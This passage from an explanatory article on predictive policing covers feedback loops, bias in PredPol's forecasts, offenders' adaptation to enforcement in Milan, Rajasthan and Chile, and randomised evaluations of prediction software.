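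If the two areas have equal crime, the formula gives each 50% of patrols, which is correct. If A has twice as much crime as B, it should receive 66.7% of patrols but receives 73.2%. For the two Oakland areas, the formula gives the one with more crime 59.9% instead of 56.7%. Reports therefore correct the error fully only when crime rates are equal, and a force has little use for a forecast then.

### Weighting discoveries by the chance of a patrol

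The loop arises because the system treats a discovery in a heavily patrolled area as equal to one in an area that officers rarely visit. A force can correct for this by dividing each discovery by the probability, $p_i$, that a patrol would be in that area at the time:

$$\hat{C} = \sum_i \frac{1}{p_i}$$

Here $\hat{C}$ is the estimated number of incidents that officers would have discovered in the area by patrolling it every day. Suppose a patrol has a 90% chance of going to A each day and a 10% chance of going to B, and discovers one incident per visit. After 100 days, A has about 90 discoveries and B about 10. Dividing these counts by 0.9 and 0.1 gives about 100 for each area.

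Ensign and colleagues achieve the same effect by discarding records at random. In this example, they would drop 90% of the discoveries from A and 10% of those from B. They tested the method on PredPol's algorithm in 300 simulated one-year runs. The uncorrected predictions varied widely between runs and did not settle at the right ratio. The correction made them vary around that ratio, though they were still noisy.

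The correction applies only to discovered incidents, since the model assumes that patrols do not affect reports. A force using it must therefore record how it learned of each incident and how likely a patrol was to be there. The correction also relies on officers being equally observant everywhere. If they stop more people in areas that the forecast marks as risky, the data will still overstate crime there.

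The method fails completely in an area that officers never patrol. In the two-area example, the second area has no new discoveries to divide by its patrol probability, which is zero. The method works only slightly better when the probability is very small. An area with a 1% chance of a patrol each day has a 37% chance of receiving none in 100 days, in which case its estimate is zero. If a patrol goes there and discovers one incident, that incident counts as 100.

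A force therefore has to send some patrols regardless of the forecast. If it sets aside a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its patrols to spread evenly over $N$ areas, the probability that a given patrol goes to area $r$ is

$$p_r = (1-\varepsilon)f_r + \frac{\varepsilon}{N}$$

where $f_r$ is the share that the forecast would give the area. With ten patrols a day, 20 areas and $\varepsilon$ at 10%, each area receives one of these extra visits about every 20 days. The cost is a tenth of the force's patrol time.

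*A Machine Learning Evaluation Framework for Place-based Algorithmic Patrol Management* (Purves and Jenkins, 2023) also recommends choosing patrol locations partly at random, but only from places that the forecast already rates as high-risk. This would spread patrols more widely but produce no data on the places left out.

They also suggest leaving the data from recommended patrols out of retraining. This breaks the loop directly but discards some useful information about where crime occurs. Officers' tactics also affect the loop. A police car parked in plain view may deter speeding about as well as traffic stops do, without adding records that send more officers to the same road.

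### PredPol and its developers' reply

*Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) describes how PredPol's earthquake-based model worked in Los Angeles. The software divided the city into squares 150 metres wide and used the past 365 days of crime records. It estimated how likely each crime was to be an "aftershock" of an earlier one, then used those estimates to update the background crime rate and the size and duration of the aftershock effect. It repeated these two steps until the results settled. The software ranked the squares again each day, and commanders received a map of the top 20 for each shift.

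An important weakness of the comparison with earthquakes is that police officers are in only a few places at once. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) quotes the journalist Caroline Haskins's observation that seismographs are everywhere, so they detect an earthquake wherever it happens.

PredPol's developers reply that it relied on crimes reported by victims. In Los Angeles it predicted burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles. The company's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, told The Markup, a US news organisation, that some areas received more predictions because people there reported more crime. He said the company advised police not to include offences that have no clear victim and leave officers a lot of discretion, such as drug crimes.

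This is a good answer to the Oakland simulation, which used drug crime. Purves and Jenkins think that using data from the community rather than from officers is perhaps the most significant single remedy, though "not a panacea". But police departments did not always follow the company's advice. The Markup found nearly 9,600 predictions of drug-related offences in Piscataway, New Jersey, alone.

### Where the predictions fell

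The Markup's 2021 analysis covers more than 5.9 million predictions that PredPol made for 38 US cities and counties between 2018 and 2021 and left on an unsecured server. The reporters compared the 5% or so of neighbourhoods with the most predictions to the 5% or so with the fewest. The table shows in how many of the 38 places each demographic group made up a larger share of residents in those neighbourhoods than in the whole city or county.

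| Group | Most predictions | Fewest predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Black residents | 25 | 6 |
| Latino residents | 21 | 7 |
| White residents | 8 | 28 |

Low-income households were also overrepresented in the neighbourhoods with the most predictions in 27 of the 38 places.

These figures show where the predictions fell, but The Markup could not test whether they were accurate, and almost no department would disclose how its officers had responded. In Plainfield, New Jersey, the available records show officers responding to fewer than 2% of predictions. If those records are complete, the software could hardly have caused a feedback loop there. Arrest data from 11 departments showed no strong link between predictions and arrests. The analysis is therefore good evidence that the predictions followed existing patterns of policing, but weak evidence that they made those patterns worse.

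The number of reports depends on people's willingness to report as well as on crime, so MacDonald's reply does not settle the matter either. Suppose two areas each have 100 burglaries, and victims report 60 of them in the first area and 40 in the second. A forecast based on those reports predicts more burglaries in the first area, even though officers discovered none of them themselves. Semsar and colleagues describe a simulation of Bogotá by Nil-Jana Akpinar and others in which districts where victims reported less crime received fewer predicted hotspots, whatever their true crime rate.

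Low reporting can therefore hide a neighbourhood's need for protection. If residents distrust the police and rarely call them, a system trained on reports will send too few patrols, while one trained on crimes that police discover may send too many. A survey that asks people about crimes they have suffered, including unreported ones, can help to show which error is occurring. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes a cheaper first check, which compares each area's reporting pattern with those of similar areas. According to the paper, an unusual pattern does not show how much crime is missing from the data.

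### Recent simulations

Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore. They compared PredPol's method with simpler hotspot maps, which send officers where crimes have been most concentrated over the past month or over at least a year. They tested each method in eight settings, combining 40 or 400 officers, all crimes or only aggravated assaults, and data with or without residents' reports.

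PredPol's method had the highest average accuracy, measured as the share of crimes that officers detected, in seven of the eight settings. But its patrols became more unequally distributed across neighbourhoods in all eight, compared with six for the one-month map and three for the longer-term map. By the last day, the longer-term map was the most accurate in six settings, so a short trial could favour a system that would do worse over several years.

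The direction of the bias depended on the data. PredPol's patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods with assault records, and towards White neighbourhoods in most settings with records of all crimes. A city cannot assume that a feedback loop found in Oakland will shift patrols towards the same kinds of neighbourhood elsewhere.

The simulation treats recorded crime as if it were all crime and gives every neighbourhood the same reporting rate, so it cannot measure any bias already in Baltimore's records. It also gives each officer a 50% chance of detecting any crime in the neighbourhood. That is probably far too high for burglary and would make the loop stronger than it is in practice.

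Other recent work also treats feedback as a risk to test for before deployment. *FairSense* (2025) simulates how fair a system remains over time and uses predictive policing as one of its examples. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) lists feedback loops among the risks of hotspot prediction and describes them as worse for offences that officers discover, for instance through stop and search.

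### When a patrol prevents the predicted crime

Patrols can also distort the data in the opposite direction, because a correct forecast looks wrong if the patrol deters the crime. Mohler and colleagues note that their model does not account for police interrupting a series of crimes.

In their data from the Southwest division of Los Angeles, for example, 46 of 986 crimes (4.7%) occurred inside the predicted squares on days when officers did not receive the algorithm's predictions. On days when officers received them, the figure was 38 of 981 (3.9%). The researchers, several of whom founded PredPol or held stock in it, expected a fall because patrols should prevent some crime. But a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

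Retraining on these records can make patrols move back and forth between places. Suppose one street would have ten burglaries a month without a patrol and another would have seven, and a patrol prevents 40% of the burglaries on the street it covers. If the patrol starts on the first street, recorded burglaries there fall to six, so the second street looks worse and the patrol moves. The first street then returns to ten, and the patrol moves back. A system that uses a full year of records, as PredPol did, would react more slowly.

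Whether patrols raise or lower the records depends on the crime. Let $r$ be the share of crimes that people report, $q$ the chance that a patrol discovers an unreported one, and $\delta$ the share of crimes that the patrol prevents. If patrols don't affect reporting, the ratio of recorded crime with a patrol to recorded crime without one is

$$\frac{(1-\delta)\,[\,r+(1-r)q\,]}{r}$$

Suppose patrols prevent 20% of both burglaries and drug offences. If people report half of all burglaries and patrols discover 2% of the rest, recorded burglary falls by 18%. If people report only 2% of drug offences and patrols discover 20% of the rest, recorded drug crime rises more than eightfold, even though fewer offences occur. A force that combines both crimes in one forecast could therefore move patrols away from streets where they prevent burglary and towards streets where they mainly find drugs.

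## Whether offenders learn to exploit police predictions

Offenders can also make a forecast wrong on purpose. To do so, they must notice a pattern in what the police do, be able to act differently, and benefit from the change. For example, a burglar who avoids a patrolled street gains little if the next one has nothing worth stealing.

To evade place-based prediction, offenders only need to avoid the patrols. But other systems predict a known offender's next crime from earlier ones, and to evade those, offenders would have to give up habits they may have formed for good reasons.

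The evidence on whether people learn to evade enforcement is mixed. Robbers in Milan kept to their habits for years while the police used those habits to catch them. Drivers in India and fish sellers in Chile adapted to enforcement within weeks. They could see it happening and could evade it easily.

### Robbers' habits in Milan

Two police forces patrol Milan, the Polizia and the Carabinieri. In January 2008, the Polizia began to use KeyCrime, software that predicts the next robbery by a particular group. Mario Venturi, a police officer, developed it after noticing that robbers tended to repeat their methods. After each robbery of a business, a team of four officers interviews the victims and collects camera footage. They use the software to link robberies that share at least one robber or vehicle. Patrols then receive a report that includes photographs of the group and lists its likely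 targets and neighbourhoods, and the likely day and time of its next robbery.

In *Crime is Terribly Revealing*, Mastrobuoni (2019) used 2,167 robberies between January 2008 and June 2011 to measure how predictable groups of robbers were. For each repeat robbery, he checked whether the group did what it had most often done before.

| Choice | Matched the group's usual choice | If all options were equally likely |
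|---|---|---|
| Type of business (18 types) | 70.3% | 5.5% |
| Neighbourhood (22 squares) | 34.2% | 4.5% |
| Time of day (4 police shifts) | 50.1% | 25.0% |
| Day of the week | 17.4% | 14.2% |

The last column somewhat overstates how predictable robbers were, because some types of business are popular with all robbers. But the difference is still large after accounting for this. Bank robberies made up less than 15% of all robberies, yet a group that had mostly robbed banks chose a bank next time in almost 80% of cases. The day of the week was hard to predict, but 58% of repeat robberies came within a week of the last one, so patrols did not have to wait long.

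Robbers would have lost money by being less predictable. They were more likely to repeat a choice after a lucrative robbery, and those who varied the type of business tended to steal less. A group that varied its targets to confuse the police would have to travel further and rob places it knew less well.

### Whether the predictions led to arrests

The two forces made a natural experiment possible. Milan has three police sectors, and at any time the Polizia covers two and the Carabinieri one. They swap sectors about every six hours, so which force deals with a robbery is largely a matter of chance. Until 2010, only the Polizia had KeyCrime's predictions. The software needs at least one earlier robbery by a group to make a prediction, so it should help with the group's later robberies but not its first.

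The table shows the clearance rate for 2008 and 2009, which is the share of robberies after which police arrested someone before the group robbed again. The counts are calculated from the percentages Mastrobuoni reports.

| Robbery in the group's series | Carabinieri | Polizia |
|---|---|---|
| First | 21 of 161 (13.0%) | 62 of 420 (14.8%) |
| Second | 1 of 34 (2.9%) | 12 of 105 (11.4%) |
| Third | 2 of 23 (8.7%) | 17 of 76 (22.4%) |
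| Fourth or later | 6 of 104 (5.8%) | 48 of 332 (14.5%) |

The two forces cleared about the same share of first robberies. On later ones, the Polizia cleared 15.0% and the Carabinieri 5.6%. After allowing for the small difference on first robberies, Mastrobuoni estimates that KeyCrime raised the clearance rate by about eight percentage points.

The Carabinieri's clearance rate for later robberies is based on only nine cleared cases, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But two other comparisons support the existence of an effect. The Polizia interviewed victims the day after a robbery, so officers could not update the prediction before a group's second robbery on the same day. The Polizia cleared under 5% of these same-day repeats, but more than 15% of repeats on the following day. The Carabinieri's clearance rate did not show a similar increase. In 2010, prosecutors made the Polizia share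 its reports, and the gap between the two forces' clearance rates for later robberies almost disappeared.

The rotation followed a fixed pattern, so a robber who understood the system could have waited for the Carabinieri to take over the sector. Mastrobuoni found no evidence that robbers did this. The Polizia handled 73% of recorded robberies, more than the two-thirds expected from its share of the city, although he suspects that the Polizia's records missed some of the Carabinieri's cases in the first year.

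Arrests also limited how much robbers could learn. If police clear a constant share $c$ of a group's robberies, the group commits $1/c$ robberies on average before an arrest. At the Carabinieri's clearance rate of 5.6%, that is about 18 robberies. Mastrobuoni's estimates of KeyCrime's effect average roughly ten percentage points, and adding that to the clearance rate reduces the number to about six. Most groups therefore had few chances to discover that their habits were helping police catch them.

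This may not last. Mastrobuoni leaves open whether criminals will work harder to be unpredictable, and in a Project Syndicate commentary he warns that wider use of such software may eventually change their habits. His data cover the software's first three and a half years in one city, and by 2011 no other Polizia department in Italy was making such individual predictions. Robbers may pay more attention once many forces use the software and defence lawyers have seen the evidence it produces.

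A police force can watch for such a change by tracking how often robbers repeat their usual choices. If the rate falls, robbers may have learned, or police may have arrested the most predictable groups. Mastrobuoni suggests such arrests as one reason the Polizia's advantage shrank after the third robbery. Comparing new groups' second robberies from year to year would help separate the two explanations, because police have had little time by then to arrest the predictable groups. If new groups also became harder to predict, learning would be a more likely explanation.

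### A weakness that robbers did not exploit

Milan's patrols were also predictable for a reason unrelated to software: they changed shifts at midnight, 7am, 1pm and 7pm. The rules required crews to hand over on the street, but the police had so few cars that many crews had to drive back to headquarters and give their car to the next crew. This could leave a neighbourhood without a patrol for a few minutes.

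In *Police Disruption and Performance*, Mastrobuoni (2019) studied the effect with the same robbery data. Police cleared 9.1% of robberies committed within 15 minutes of a shift change and 14.8% of the rest. After allowing for time of day, he estimated that shift changes reduced the chance of an arrest by about 30%. The drop was concentrated among businesses more than 15 minutes' drive from headquarters, as expected if the journey caused it.

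Robbers could have exploited this by choosing distant businesses at shift changes, but they do not appear to have done so. About 16% of robberies happened during shift changes, which make up only 8% of the day. However, many businesses close for lunch or for the night around the same times, and robbers often strike just before closing. If robbers had known about the gap in patrols, the increase should have been larger at distant businesses, and it was not.

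Mastrobuoni also found no sign that a few expert robbers had learned to exploit police shift changes. Robbers who struck at shift changes did not steal more or carry firearms more often, and having done it once did not make a group more likely to do it again.

The most likely explanation is that robbers never noticed the weakness at shift changes. The public did not know how the rotation worked, and nobody outside the police could predict which neighbourhood would lose its car on a given day. Police cars also stayed visible on the roads while travelling to and from headquarters. Robbers could not easily learn the pattern from experience either. Ten robberies at shift changes would lead to about 0.9 arrests on average, compared with 1.5 for ten at other times, and a first arrest usually stops a robber from committing more robberies. Someone who has committed six robberies may therefore not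 see a weakness that is obvious in 2,167 police records.

### Whether crime moves elsewhere

Displacement is the movement of crime to another place, time, target or method in response to policing. An offender can see a police car and commit the crime elsewhere without understanding how a forecast works. Displacement therefore shows that offenders can change their behavior, but not that they have learned to exploit a prediction system.

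Between 2008 and 2011, bank robberies in Milan fell from about 1.4 to about 0.5 a month per 100,000 residents, according to figures that the Italian Banking Association collected independently of the police. Robberies also fell in the surrounding province, though by a smaller proportion, which suggests that robbers did not simply move to the suburbs. Thefts and other crimes in the province kept rising, but Mastrobuoni found no sign that they rose faster after the police began using KeyCrime.

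However, the evidence that robbers did not switch to other crimes is weak. The city had about 149,000 recorded crimes in 2009, compared with roughly 600 business robberies a year. Even if many robbers had turned to theft, total recorded crime would have changed very little.

Experiments with other kinds of concentrated policing have had mixed results, according to *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024). Some found little displacement, and one found that crime also fell in areas near the patrolled places. A trial in Bogotá found signs that extra patrols pushed property crime to other streets but had little such effect on violent crime. This difference is plausible because a thief can usually find another car to break into, whereas a violent quarrel often involves particular people in a particular place.

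Most of these studies look for displaced crime in the surrounding streets. Mastrobuoni points out that offenders may move to a similar target further away. A bank robber might choose a bank across the city instead of the bakery next door, which a study that counted only nearby crime would miss.

### Drink-driving checkpoints in Rajasthan

Banerjee and colleagues directly tested whether drunk drivers learn to avoid police checkpoints in Rajasthan, India, in 2010 and 2011. Police chiefs first ranked the three best roads in their area for catching drunk drivers. The researchers then randomly assigned some stations to hold every checkpoint on the best road and others to rotate among all three. *Neighborhood*, a summary from the Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy, lists 147 stations with checkpoints and 76 without. Each station in the programme held one to three checkpoints a week, between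 7pm and 10pm, for one to three months.

If drivers did not learn, the fixed checkpoints should have worked better, because they were always on the best road. In fact, rotating checkpoints reduced night-time accidents by 35% and night-time deaths by 36% during the campaign and the following 90 days, though the result for deaths is less certain. The fixed checkpoints had much smaller effects that could be due to chance. The two kinds together reduced accidents by 17% and deaths by 25%. (The paper's abstract, like that of the 2019 version by Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, credits these last two figures to rotating checkpoints alone, but its results section gives them for all checkpoints.)

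Arrests also suggest that drivers learned. At fixed checkpoints, police caught fewer drunk drivers per night when they held checkpoints more often, and fewer as the weeks passed. At rotating checkpoints, the number caught per night stayed steady. Since accidents did not fall significantly around the fixed checkpoints, many drivers probably changed their route instead of staying sober.

But drunk drivers did not simply move to the second-best road. After the campaign, police held one last checkpoint there in each area that took part. Compared with areas without a campaign, they caught 63% fewer drunk drivers where checkpoints had rotated and 32% fewer where they had been fixed on the best road. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that drivers who had met police on one road suspected that the other was risky too. Where checkpoints had been fixed, this caution lasted about 39 days. People who know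 that enforcement exists but not where it will be may therefore avoid more places than the police visit.

What offenders learn about policing can help the police as well as harm them. Drunk drivers who learn that checkpoints are always on the same road can avoid it and keep offending, but learning that checkpoints could be on any road gives them a reason to stop driving drunk.

Senior officers chose the roads for the trial and the researchers randomised the rotation, so no prediction algorithm was involved. Drivers also had a lot to learn, because checkpoints had been extremely rare. Surveyors who visited the comparison stations on 925 nights saw only seven checkpoints. Where drivers already expect checks, a change in the schedule might produce a smaller response.

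### Fish inspections in Chile

People can adapt without moving. Chile bans the sale of Pacific hake every September, when the fish reproduce. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022), in *Slippery Fish*, worked with the national fishing authority to test different inspection schedules during the 2015 ban. They randomly assigned 83 of 106 groups of street-market traders to receive inspections, some on a regular schedule and others at times that were hard to predict, and varied how often inspectors came. A trader caught with illegal hake lost the fish and faced a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings.

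To see what happened when inspectors were absent, the researchers sent people posing as shoppers to try to buy hake. The table shows how much each kind of inspection changed the share of stalls willing to sell hake, compared with markets that had neither inspections nor the trial's publicity campaign.

| Inspections | Change in stalls selling hake | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | −6.0 percentage points | 8.3 |
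| Unpredictable | −19.2 percentage points | 9.4 |
| Frequent | −7.0 percentage points | 9.5 |
| Infrequent | −16.2 percentage points | 9.0 |

Unpredictable inspections worked significantly better than predictable ones. Frequent inspections appeared to do worse than infrequent ones, but chance alone would produce a difference that large more than a quarter of the time. The researchers' claim that extra inspections backfired therefore needs confirmation elsewhere.

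Their explanation is that traders learn from each visit that inspections are common, which discourages selling, but also how inspectors search, which makes evasion easier. Some traders moved hake from the display to a cooler behind the price board. Others put fresh fish on ice and claimed they had frozen it in August, before the ban. Inspectors were less likely to fine traders for hake sold as frozen, although many traders admitted to the undercover shoppers that it was fresh.

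The paper's model makes the trade-off precise. Let $v$ be the profit from selling hake, $\Omega$ the fine, $\hat\theta$ the trader's estimate of the chance of an inspection, $g$ the chance that hiding the fish works, and $k$ the cost of hiding it. The expected profits are

$$U_{\text{open}} = v - \Omega\hat\theta \qquad\qquad U_{\text{hidden}} = v - \Omega\hat\theta(1-g) - k$$

Suppose the profit from selling hake is 1, the fine is 18 and hiding the fish costs 0.1. A trader who expects an inspection 5% of the time gains 0.1 on average by selling openly. If a few visits raise that estimate to 10%, selling openly loses 0.8 on average, so the trader stops. But once the trader learns to hide the fish with a 70% success rate, selling it hidden gains 0.36 on average, and the trader starts selling again. An agency that counted only visible hake would think its inspections were still working.

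Some fish sellers in Chile seem to have responded to inspections by hiding fresh hake or claiming it was frozen. In markets with inspections alone, the share of stalls openly displaying fresh hake fell by 17.8 percentage points. When the researchers also counted hidden and supposedly frozen hake, the fall was 13.0 points and no longer statistically significant. Police data could mislead in the same way if drug dealers moved indoors, because street patrols would record fewer sales even if people bought just as many drugs.

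Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's trial shows that people can learn from how officials enforce a rule, whether an algorithm or a person sets the schedule, although it did not test an AI system either. Fish sellers may learn faster than burglars because they work in the same places every week, can watch inspectors search other stalls and usually stay in business after a fine.

### A simple patrol game

The two trials suggest that police should make patrols harder to predict, but sending them out completely at random would ignore what a forecast says about crime. Game theory offers a way to use both. Suppose a single patrol covers two areas. An offence that the patrol does not interrupt gains the offender 3 in area A and 1 in area B. An offender who meets the patrol gains nothing and suffers a cost of 2. If the patrol is in area $i$ with probability $p_i$, the expected gain from an offence there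 is

$$(1-p_i)\,v_i - p_i\,c$$

where $v_i$ is the gain from an uninterrupted offence and $c$ is the cost of meeting the patrol. The table compares three ways of choosing where to patrol.

| Patrol's location | Offender's expected gain in A | Offender's expected gain in B |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | −2 | 1 |
| A or B with equal probability | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| A with probability 5/8, B with probability 3/8 | −1/8 | −1/8 |

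If the patrol always goes to A, where the offender could gain more, the offender goes to B and gains 1. If the patrol chooses each area with equal probability, it deters crime in B but not in A. If it chooses A with probability 5/8 and B with probability 3/8, the offender would lose 1/8 on average in either area, and so does better to stay at home.

The daily choice must be random. If the police instead repeat a rota of five days in A and then three in B, the proportions are the same, but an offender who works out the rota can always choose the unpatrolled area. The offender then gains 1 on each of the five days and 3 on each of the other three, an average of 1.75 a day. This is worse for the police than patrolling A every day.

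Sending a small share of patrols to random areas is not enough to deter offenders either, because deterrence needs far more coverage of B than data collection does. As described earlier, police may send a tenth of patrols to areas chosen at random to correct their crime data. If a forecast sent the rest to A, the patrol would be in B only 5% of the time, and an offender would still gain 0.85 on average from an offence there.

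Even the best patrol probabilities may fail to deter crime when the police have too few patrols. To deter crime in an area, the chance of a patrol there must be at least $v_i/(v_i+c)$. This minimum is 3/5 in A and 1/3 in B, which add up to 14/15, so one patrol is just enough. A third area like B would raise the total to 19/15, and one patrol could then no longer make crime unprofitable everywhere, however the police randomised it.

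The game also makes several generous assumptions:

- The offender knows the probabilities but not where the patrol is today.
- The police know what each offence is worth to the offender.
- The patrol interrupts every offence in the area it covers.
- The offender weighs gains and losses by their averages and has no third area to go to.

The result depends most on the assumption about interruptions. If the patrol noticed only half of the offences in its area, an offender would still gain 1/2 on average from an offence in A, even with the patrol there every day. Real patrols miss far more than half, so the exact probabilities of 5/8 and 3/8 don't apply in practice. The more useful lesson is that police should sometimes patrol the second-best target, and that offenders should not be able to tell when.

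### Secrecy and disclosure

Police forces often argue that publishing how a prediction system works would help criminals evade it. The shift changes in Milan give this argument some support, since robbers apparently failed to exploit a serious weakness they did not know about. If a newspaper had printed when and where patrols would be missing, some robbers might have used the information.

But secrecy has less effect when enforcement is visible. People learned the checkpoint schedule in Rajasthan and the inspectors' methods in Chile by watching, without needing them to be published. Similarly, a patrol car outside a block of flats shows everyone who lives there where police expect crime. To slow this learning, police have to make the patrols themselves less predictable.

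Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the system. The Markup's analysis of PredPol, for example, depended on predictions that the company had failed to secure. Without access to the predictions and records of how officers respond, residents cannot tell whether a system is accurate, whether it keeps sending police to the same neighbourhoods for bad reasons, or whether offenders have already learned to avoid it.

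The patrol game suggests that police can safely disclose a good deal. They could publish the probabilities of 5/8 and 3/8 without weakening the patrol, as long as they kept each day's choice secret. Publication might even help, because without it an offender who wrongly believed the patrol was always in A would go to B and discover the mistake only after meeting the police.

Banerjee and colleagues found a similar benefit when they simulated different campaigns. Given what drivers in Rajasthan believed at the start, the best campaign would have lasted 100 days, because police had to convince them that any road could have a checkpoint. If drivers had known the strategy from the beginning, the best campaign would have lasted only 20 days, with 90% of checkpoints on the most popular road. The trial did not test announcing the strategy to drivers, so this result depends on the model.

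In an economic model by Shota Ichihashi, secrecy about the data that police collect can raise crime. For example, detailed data could let police concentrate on the people most likely to offend, which gives everyone else less reason to fear being caught. Police might then deter more crime by collecting less data, but only if the public can see that they have done so. If collection is secret, people will assume that the police gather whatever they can, so a private decision to collect less will not change anyone's behaviour. This is a theoretical possibility, not evidence that secrecy has raised crime in any particular city.

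The most sensitive information is where patrols will go next. A force can withhold that and still publish the system's purpose, the types of data it uses, its error rates and the results of independent tests. It can also release predictions after a delay, so that researchers can compare them with what happened. The right delay depends on how quickly the predictions change. If the same few blocks rank highest every month, last month's map reveals most of this month's, and the force may need to wait longer or give researchers confidential access.

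## Testing whether a police prediction system works

Patrols may prevent the crimes that a prediction system forecasts, so a police force cannot judge the system just by counting how many forecasts came true. The force has to test separately whether the forecasts match crime when nobody acts on them, whether acting on them reduces crime, and whether a simple map of past crime would do as well. The answers can differ, because accurate forecasts do not reduce crime if officers ignore them, and patrols can reduce crime on streets that an experienced sergeant would have picked without the software.

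### Forecasts that went unused in Plainfield

The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) compares 23,631 forecasts that Plainfield, New Jersey, bought from PredPol (renamed Geolitica in 2021) with the crimes reported there between February and December 2018. Each forecast was for one type of crime, in a square about 500 feet (150 metres) wide, during a police shift of just over 11 hours. Fewer than 100 of the forecasts, under 0.5%, matched a reported crime.

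Police records show visits to only 129 of the original 23,760 squares, and The Markup left those out. If the records are complete, deterrence by patrols is unlikely to explain the forecasts' low accuracy. According to The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), city officials said they never used the forecasts to direct patrols and the visits were coincidences. But a former sergeant claimed on the company's website to train more than 100 officers to patrol the squares. If he was right, the records may be incomplete. Otherwise, the result is a fair measure of how well the forecasts matched reported crime.

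The match rate still makes the software look worse than it was. Police recorded only 336 crimes of the predicted types, so even if one forecast had matched each crime, the rate would have been only 1.4%. The software correctly anticipated 34 of the 336, or 10%. A better test is to compare the number of matches with the number expected by chance:

$$\text{expected matches} = N \times C \times \frac{a}{A} \times \frac{t}{T}$$

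Here $N$ is the number of forecasts, $C$ is the number of crimes, $a/A$ is the share of the city that one square covers, and $t/T$ is the share of the study period that one shift covers. The Markup generously used squares 600 feet wide, and Plainfield covers about six square miles. Randomly placed squares would therefore have produced about three matches for robbery and aggravated assault, whereas the software produced 32. For burglary, random placement would have produced about four, and the software anticipated eight burglaries.

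The Markup's description of the software as only slightly better than throwing darts at a map is too harsh for robbery and assault, but closer to the truth for burglary. Doing better than randomly chosen squares is easy, though, because anyone who knows a city can name its worst streets. The Markup did not compare the software with a map of past crime. In Elgin, Illinois, which also used the software, the police chief wrote that many officers thought their own experience led them to similar predictions.

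### The Los Angeles trials

Mohler and colleagues, who included founders of PredPol, ran randomised trials in three Los Angeles police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, the algorithm and a crime analyst separately chose squares on a map for patrol, and officers received one of the two maps at random. The maps looked alike, and officers did not know there were two kinds. The trials covered 510 days.

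The researchers also measured accuracy on maps that officers did not receive, in one of the Los Angeles divisions and in two districts of Kent, England. The table shows the share of crimes that fell inside the chosen squares.

| Method | Maidstone, Kent | Sevenoaks, Kent | Southwest, Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 9.8% | 6.8% | 4.7% |
| Crime analyst | 6.8% | 4.0% | 2.1% |
| Map of the past 7 days | 6.2% | 3.5% | 2.9% |
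| Map of the past 3 days | 2.9% | 3.0% | 1.8% |
| Random squares | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

The algorithm did best everywhere, but it used a year of data, while the simple maps used no more than a week. Its selected squares also changed slowly. In Southwest, 97% were the same the next day and 62% a month later, while the analyst repeated only 27% from one day to the next. Much of the algorithm's advantage may therefore have come from using enough data to identify long-term trouble spots, which a count of the past year's crimes would also find. In the Baltimore simulation described earlier, a longer-term map eventually beat PredPol's method in most settings, which is consistent with this explanation.

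Mohler and colleagues report an average 7.4% reduction in crime "as a function of patrol time" on days when officers had the algorithm's map. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Hot Spot Police Patrolling with Predictive Models vs. Crime Analysts* gives this reduction as 4.3 fewer crimes a week at average patrol levels. On days when officers had a crime analyst's map instead, the effect was less than half as large and not statistically significant. The Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy's *Micro Places* rates Mohler's study as very rigorous and the method as effective.

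However, the trials randomised the maps but not the patrol time. Officers visited the squares when they had time to spare, which they were more likely to have on days with little crime. Low crime could therefore have caused some of the extra patrol time, rather than the patrols reducing crime. The weaker result on analyst days is evidence against this explanation, since the same problem should have affected those days.

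Crime counts were very close on days with the algorithm's map and days with the analyst's. Foothill division had about 5.6 crimes a day with either map, and North Hollywood had 8.7 with the algorithm's and 8.9 with the analyst's. (The counts for Southwest leave out some analyst shifts.) CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime programmes, nevertheless presents the 7.4% as a difference from analyst days. Any benefit of switching from an analyst to the algorithm was too small for the trials to measure directly. There could still be an effect, because a true difference of about 4% would be no larger than ordinary chance variation.

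### Shreveport and Philadelphia

An experiment in Shreveport, Louisiana, came closer to testing software against a simple map. In 2012, three police districts planned operations against property crime with a statistical forecast, while three others used conventional crime maps. The evaluation found no significant difference in crime between the two groups. With only six districts and an uneven police response, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

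*The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) tested different ways of acting on a crime forecast. Software called HunchLab chose three squares in each district for an eight-hour shift each day. The researchers randomly assigned 20 police districts to four equal groups. Officers in the first group heard about the forecast squares at roll-call. The second group also had a marked car to patrol the squares, and the third had an unmarked car. The fourth had no access to the forecasts. The trial spent three months on property crime and three on violent crime.

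When marked cars patrolled the squares, property crime in and around them was 31% lower than expected. It was 40% lower in the eight hours after the patrol, so there was no sign that offenders waited for the car to leave. Neither of the other approaches meaningfully reduced property crime, and none of the three clearly reduced violent crime.

But Ratcliffe told a workshop, reported in the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), that the 31% difference amounted to about three crimes in three months. The equivalent areas in the five districts without forecasts had only 68 property crimes during the whole phase, so chance could plausibly explain the difference. The trial also had no group in which a marked car patrolled squares chosen from a simple map, so any benefit may have come from the car rather than the forecasts.

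### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

Chicago's police used a model that scored people instead of places. In a 2013 pilot, commanders received the names of the 426 people the model rated most at risk of involvement in gun violence. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, compared them with similar people who were not on the list. Those on the list were no less likely to be victims of a shooting or homicide, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting.

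The researchers suggested that some officers may have used the list to find suspects in shootings that had already happened. If so, scoring the list against later arrests would have made it look more accurate than it was. Victimisation was the better outcome to measure because officers could not raise it by looking harder at the people named. The pilot's results apply only to an early version of the model. Chicago changed it several times and had ended the programme by early 2020.

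### Less serious crime and wider racial disparities

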